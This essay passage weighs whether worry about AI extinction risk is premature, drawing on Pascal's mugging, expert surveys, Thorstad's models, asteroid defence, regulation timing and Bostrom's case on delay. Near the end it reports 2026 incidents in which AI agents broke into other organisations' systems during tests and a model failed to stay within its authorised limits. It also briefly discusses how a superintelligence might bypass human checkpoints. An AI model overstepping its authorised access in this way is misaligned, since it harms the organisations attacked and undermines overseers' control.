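Expected-value reasoning seems to let anyone win an argument by naming a large enough number. Bostrom (2009) presents this worry as a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*, a name Yudkowsky had coined two years earlier.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal finds this promise much less believable than the first.

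The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised. At those odds, the expected gain is 100 happy days, and Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one. He can find no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

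People who doubt that AI is dangerous can reasonably feel that the argument for worrying about it resembles the mugger's. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a closer parallel, in which a stranger in a pub wants a pint and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action might affect it.

Pascal's reply to the 2,000-fold offer is good. His wallet holds 10 livres, so the mugger is promising 20,000, and the deal is bad if the chance of getting them is below one in 2,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If each increase in the promise makes it less believable by a larger factor, no promise is big enough to make the deal worth taking.

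The mugger can also choose his number after hearing Pascal's probability. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone alive can't raise the number in this way, because there are only 8 billion people. If a sceptic lowers the probability a thousandfold, the expected deaths fall a thousandfold. The comparison with the mugger is much fairer if the person responds by counting trillions of future people, and then trillions more around other stars.

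### Ignoring tiny chances

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. It argues that otherwise people who follow expected value will sometimes end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

An example in *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how this could happen. The devil offers a person with one year left to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. The person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years in exchange for a chance about 0.1% lower, and keeps making similar offers. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the day.

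Ignoring tiny chances would stop the trades at some point, but it isn't clear where the threshold should be, and dangers that are each below it can add up. If there are a thousand separate dangers, each with a chance of one in two million, the chance that at least one happens is about one in 2,000. Someone who ignores everything below one in a million would prepare for none of them.

The rule also goes wrong when many people work together. In the invented example, cutting the risk by a hundredth lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 40,000. If a thousand researchers share the work equally, each of them lowers it by one in 40 million. Under a rule that ignores such small changes, none of them should do the work, even though each saves 200 lives on average. Voters are in a similar position, since each has only a tiny chance of deciding an election.

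Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends the opposite view, that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough benefit can outweigh a guaranteed good. He admits that this is counterintuitive. It could mean letting someone die of malaria to fund research that will almost certainly fail but might one day make infinitely many blissful lives possible. But he argues that rejecting the view is worse, because people who reject it must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts our intuitions about small chances. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance.

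Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that Wilkinson's view would leave us always chasing infinite benefits, because nobody can be completely sure that such benefits are impossible, and on this view any chance of one beats any finite good. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) thinks a rational person may give small chances of enormous gains or losses more weight or less, but that the most sweeping versions of both views are irrational.

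That seems the most sensible position, but the case for working on AI risk may not depend on it. The dispute is about the last row of the table. The chance in the first row is one in 400, and people routinely guard against much smaller ones. They are right to wear seat belts, for example, even though the chance that one will save their life on any one car journey is far lower.

### Whether the chance is tiny

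AI Impacts asked researchers about the danger in its 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the 2,778 respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, at 5% or more, which is far above one in a million.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, refused to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He complained that many were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom, and that they focused on how much to worry rather than on careful analysis of the risks. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich said almost any result from questions like these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven,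 a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, and objected that the survey contained no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Grace answered that people need to know whether most AI researchers think the danger is real, and that at least one survey should include that question.

Dietterich is right that the assumption matters. The overall chance of catastrophe is an answer of this kind multiplied by the chance that such machines will ever exist. But for someone who puts that chance at 50%, an answer of 5% becomes 2.5%, which is still not tiny.

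His stronger complaint is that most respondents probably didn't analyse the risk carefully. Nobody asked them to justify their answers, and people may well say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The survey is therefore poor evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1% or 15%. But a sceptic who says one in a million needs to have analysed the risk much more carefully than someone who says 5%, because that is a far more confident claim.

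Only about one in seven of the invited researchers replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If everyone else would have answered zero, the median would be zero, but about 7% of those invited would still have answered 5% or more. That is some 1,400 published AI researchers who see a substantial danger.

Superforecasters gave lower figures in a separate project. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) had 80 specialists in existential risks and 89 superforecasters exchange arguments at length. Afterwards, the median specialist still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. These figures cover every cause of extinction, so the chance of extinction from AI must be smaller. Specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried, while superforecasters have shown their skill mainly on questions about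 the next few years.

We therefore can't say confidently what the chance is. Informed people give figures from well under 1% to far above 5%, and none of them can show that they are right. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion can fairly compare AI risk to the mugger's promise, but they would have to defend that figure against the many experts who disagree.

### Danger in every century

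Greaves and colleagues, like Bostrom, think preventing extinction is enormously valuable because so many people could live in the future. Thorstad (2022) raises a different objection to this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He points out that if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long enough for most of those people to be born.

He begins with a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each brings the same risk of extinction *r*. The value of the future, counting each century only if humanity survives it, is

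*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, because they get this century as well as the future after it. Multiplying the two gives

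*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. Neither reduction can be worth more than one century. But cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

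Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That claim assumes that the future holds 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years, and that the cut applies to the risk over that whole period. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, and people today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries.

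Thorstad also corrects a published estimate for biosecurity. One version of the estimate found that a $250 billion programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, and the programme helps only in its own century, Thorstad calculates a cost of $35,000 to $100,000 per year of life, or $1,800 to $5,000 if the total risk is 1%. His benchmark for the best health charities is about $100.

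The solution is to suppose that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might go through a "time of perils" after they gain powerful technology, and be fairly safe if they survive it. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, calculates the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for one century. If the perils last for two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If they last for twenty centuries, it is worth 0.4 of a century. Similarly, a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive it. If they face the same danger every day for a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

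Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because new technology keeps creating new risks and he sees no good reason to expect humanity to become wise enough to manage them. However, he sets aside the argument that an advanced AI that people could control might end the time of perils by managing all the other dangers. If so, building such an AI would be worth far more than his basic model implies. But this depends on people being willing to give the AI that much power, and on the AI using it well.

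Even modest confidence in Sagan's idea also makes the expected value large again. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut in risk is worth 160 centuries. For someone who gives that story a 10% chance, the cut is worth about 16 centuries on average. Thorstad can reply that this again multiplies a doubtful probability by a very large number.

His argument works well against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else, but it is a weak reason to do nothing. Even in the basic model, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth is worth a hundredth of a century of human life, or one more year for everybody. The argument also doesn't affect the 200,000 lives in the invented example, because those people already exist.

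### Asteroid defence

Governments already spend money to guard against asteroid impacts, an unlikely disaster of this size. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, so the chance in any century is roughly one in 1.5 million. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. The system would save an expected 50 million lives at $400 each if we count their 100 trillion future people, or 4,000 lives at $5 million each if we count only the 8 billion people alive now. Bed nets save lives for far less than $5 million each, although rich countries do spend that much per life on some safety measures.

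Nobody has built such a system. The United States started by finding the asteroids, which is cheaper. NASA's yearly budget for this work and related defence rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. By 2011 astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Thorstad cites an estimate that the early searches saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each, but the estimate also counts the lives of future people.

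In September 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid by crashing its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little over half a tonne, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that was no threat to the Earth. Dimorphos took nearly 12 hours to orbit a larger asteroid. NASA would have been satisfied with changing that time by 73 seconds, and the crash shortened it by about 33 minutes. The mission cost around $325 million. It showed that people can push a small asteroid off course, but one 10 kilometres wide would be roughly 250,000 times as heavy as Dimorphos.

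So governments have prepared for a disaster decades or centuries before it could happen, even though it is far less likely than most researchers think an AI disaster is. Few people call this premature. It's hard to argue that a danger deserves no early work just because it is improbable.

A sceptic can answer that the survey's 5% is an opinion, while the one in a million for asteroids is close to a measurement. Scientists estimate the asteroid risk from craters and from counts of asteroids in the sky, and new observations can quickly correct the estimate for a particular asteroid. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within about a week, more observations had brought it close to zero. Nobody can do this for AI, because no human-level AI has ever arrived, so there is no frequency to count, and because the danger depends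 on what companies and governments decide to do.

This is a good reason to be unsure how much to spend on AI, but not to treat the risk as zero. Astronomers didn't know whether any particular large asteroid was heading for Earth, so they spent a few million dollars a year to find out.

Protection can also create new dangers. *High risk, low reward* reports that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. If the odds of an asteroid strike are one in a million, even a slight chance of misuse could make the defence more dangerous than the asteroids.

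## What early concern costs

Work on a distant danger takes money and people, and warnings about it take up public attention. According to premise 4, all of these would do more good elsewhere. Critics also say that early concern leads to bad laws, discredits the people who give warnings and delays technology that could save lives. How much is lost depends on what the worried people ask for. A ban on training large models could delay technology a great deal, but a research grant would not delay it at all.

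### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that focusing on extinction could itself do harm. (Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google.) Governments pass only so many laws a year, they wrote, and academics can't study every risk. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public debate tends to settle on one thing. If it settles on rogue superintelligence, mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI get less attention. A *Nature* editorial that summer, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about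 "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Richards and colleagues add that rules written for a future superintelligence may work against present needs. Limiting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous one from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies.

Those who think worrying about extinction can wait argue that people would see it coming. A superintelligence would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories before it could do without humanity, and each would be a "checkpoint" where people could step in. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction would come without warning. But a checkpoint is useful only if someone is watching for it, and a company that automates a port is unlikely to consider whether it has passed one.

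They object only to making extinction risk one of society's highest priorities. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they say some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, is useful now. Their objection is milder than premise 4, that any attention to the danger is a loss.

Ng's version is more of an accusation. Lynch reports that in 2017 Ng said people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash a much more serious problem, job losses, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it.

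If either version is right, people who hear a lot about extinction should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick the best-looking results afterwards. Except for a control group that read nothing, each participant read five news headlines, with a short text under each, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

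The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing such harms.

The second experiment came closest to finding a distraction effect. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance.

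These results are good evidence against Ng's version, although years of alarming headlines might affect people differently from five headlines read in one sitting. They are weaker evidence against Richards and colleagues, who were writing largely about institutions. A minister with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes into it, even though voters can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, because proof would also require evidence that budgets and laws for present harms haven't suffered.

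Extinction may not be a very effective subject for campaigns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to displace the public's other worries, but campaigners who rely on it may be wasting their effort.

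AI researchers don't seem to be distracted either. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* that 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% other misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, and 4% mentioned the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

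This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which half of the respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster a chance of 5% or more. A homeowner can worry most about the mortgage and still think a fire likely enough to insure against. The London survey still counts against the idea that AI researchers as a group are preoccupied with extinction.

Some worries about AI's present and future harms have also merged since 2023. Richards and colleagues listed cybersecurity among the problems that would get less attention if people focused on the risk of extinction. In 2026, cybersecurity became one of the main concerns of people who fear losing control of AI, because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

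### Rules made too early

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a problem with controlling any new technology. While it is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905, for example, a city could have kept cars out of its centre with a few signs, but hardly anyone saw the need. By 1965 many people saw it, but they lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

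In the evidence dilemma that governments face over AI, the risk of waiting is that the harm happens first. The Collingridge dilemma adds that waiting also makes the remedy more expensive. Once hospitals and banks run on AI agents, a regulator who finds a fault in the agents can't just order everyone to switch them off.

Someone who thinks it is too early to regulate AI can cite the first half of the dilemma, and someone who wants to regulate it now can cite the second. The dilemma doesn't settle who is right, but it favours early measures that people can change once they know more.

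*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed case against drastic early rules. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They want governments to work to reduce uncertainty about AI, and to rely mainly on making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

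Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. Suppose a new model is very good at hacking. Under non-proliferation, a few companies guard it closely, and if one of them leaks it, the protection is gone. Under resilience, software makers fix the flaws the model can find, and hospitals keep offline backups. If the model leaks, some of these defences will fail, but others will hold. According to Stephen Downes's summary, the essay also objects that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms nobody has demonstrated, burden people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal process of government.

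This argument is strong when an attack would do limited damage to many separate targets. It is weaker against a system that people can't switch off, because such a system could keep looking for new ways through the defences. Resilience also takes time to build, and hospitals may not have their backups ready if advanced AI spreads fast. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that it will spread slowly once it exists, but the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this.

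Building resilience is also early work, though. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, and that without heavy investment, governments will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. So the best-known case against premature restrictions is also a case for spending now, before most of the attacks have happened.

### Measures that are easy to reverse

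LawAI, a legal research group, uses the term "radical optionality" for policies that keep options open while AI's future is uncertain. By that standard, requiring developers to report accidents and test results is one of the safest early measures. If dangerous AI is a century away, a legislature can let the law expire, and developers will have lost some time on paperwork. Research grants are just as easy to stop, and people trained in AI safety can find other work in computing.

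Governments can also work out, without signing an agreement, how they would check that a rival was keeping one. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord described how one side in a disarmament deal could cut its weapons in half with a huge circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. He said that people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

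A licensing system is harder to remove, because companies with licences have a reason to defend it against newcomers. A worldwide ban is harder still, since it needs inspectors and enforcement powers that may outlast the reason for them. But allowing something can also be irreversible. A company that waits a year to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can still publish them afterwards, but once they are published nobody can recall every copy.

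### Crying wolf

People who warn of a danger may lose their credibility if nothing happens. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord worries especially about forecasts that name a single year. An academic may mean the year as a median, but most listeners treat it as the date when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027. *AI 2027* was intended as an illustrative scenario, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, he writes, people working to prevent AI catastrophes may have lost much of their influence because others think events have proved them wrong.

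Ord compares a minister who ignores early dates to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. That mayor is irresponsible. But if the mayor evacuates the town, there is an 80% chance that the volcano won't erupt, and some people may then refuse to leave the next time.

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people decided there had never been a problem.

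Forecasters can reduce this risk by saying exactly what they expect to arrive and giving probabilities for several dates. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2038. If 2029 passes without it, someone who had simply said "2029" would look foolish, but Ord's probability of arrival by 2038 would fall only to 40/90, or about 44%.

But a forecast this broad is also hard to prove wrong, and a reader may suspect that the forecaster made it broad for that reason. Readers can address this by judging forecasters on many predictions at once. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. It is easier to claim that AI is far away, because nobody can prove that claim wrong until AI arrives.

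The size of the loss also depends on what the person giving the warning asked for. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would help. People who call for a pause may also be discredited if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. This is a good reason not to demand drastic action based on a date that is probably wrong. Someone who asks only for better monitoring risks much less.

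### Lives lost by waiting

Most of Bostrom's paper is about a larger harm, the deaths that would occur while superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure. Bostrom did a great deal to make existential risk from AI a serious subject, but here he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that will kill the patient anyway.

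His simplest model compares building it now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

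which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies of something else that year and so misses a launch that would have gone well. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

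| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A 10% fall in risk is relative here, so it takes a 20% risk to 18%, not to 10%. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. When progress is fast, the work is soon done and a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense at rates in between, when the risk starts high and falls steadily.

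Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study a system capable of human-level work. He therefore thinks people should move quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This is the case for waiting from Ord's work on nearsightedness, applied to pauses. It favours a late pause over an early one but gives no reason to delay the research that would make the pause useful.

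The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now, and only the length and quality of their lives. Someone who cares whether humanity continues will accept a much longer wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He guesses that if you asked them what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would think the question was crazy rather than answer even 1%. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

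Bostrom answers some of these points in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He presents the paper as working out what follows from one view among several, and doesn't claim that only existing people matter. He also says that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people in future millennia. On consent, he could add that the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch, haven't agreed to wait either. But the critics are right that most people want more from the future than a long life for themselves, and the 97% figure depends on leaving that out.

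The argument that delay would lose lives is also hard to combine with premise 2. If superintelligence is centuries away, it will arrive too late to save anyone alive today, whether or not people slow it down. Anyone who says a pause would keep it from saving people alive today must think it could come within a lifetime, so they can't also say it is too remote to worry about.

A pause has another possible cost. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to more capable AI from the danger of living with the AI that already exists. A pause stops the first but prolongs the second. If safety research makes existing systems safer as the pause goes on, a pause of *δ* months adds as much exposure to them as

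(1 − e^(−*mδ*)) / *m*

months at the original level of danger, where *m* is how fast the research reduces it. If *m* is 0.1, a six-month pause adds about 4.5 months' worth. In return, people have better protection when development resumes. But if the research achieves nothing, they get the full six months of exposure and no benefit, so a company that pauses needs to have work ready for its safety researchers to do.

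### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

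At Bostrom's rate, about 2.4 million people die in two weeks. OpenAI's August pause would have caused that many deaths only if it had delayed, by the full two weeks, a cure that would have saved them all, which is very unlikely because other companies were still working.

The US government did less. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is named after superintelligence, but it covers only company checks such as auditing, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. He had already rejected binding guardrails, though OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month.

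More than a decade of warnings about superintelligence had not persuaded the federal government to accept binding limits, so the fear that such warnings would lead to premature federal law had not come true. The companies stopped work because of faults they had seen in their own systems, and the government settled for checks that the companies were willing to agree to.
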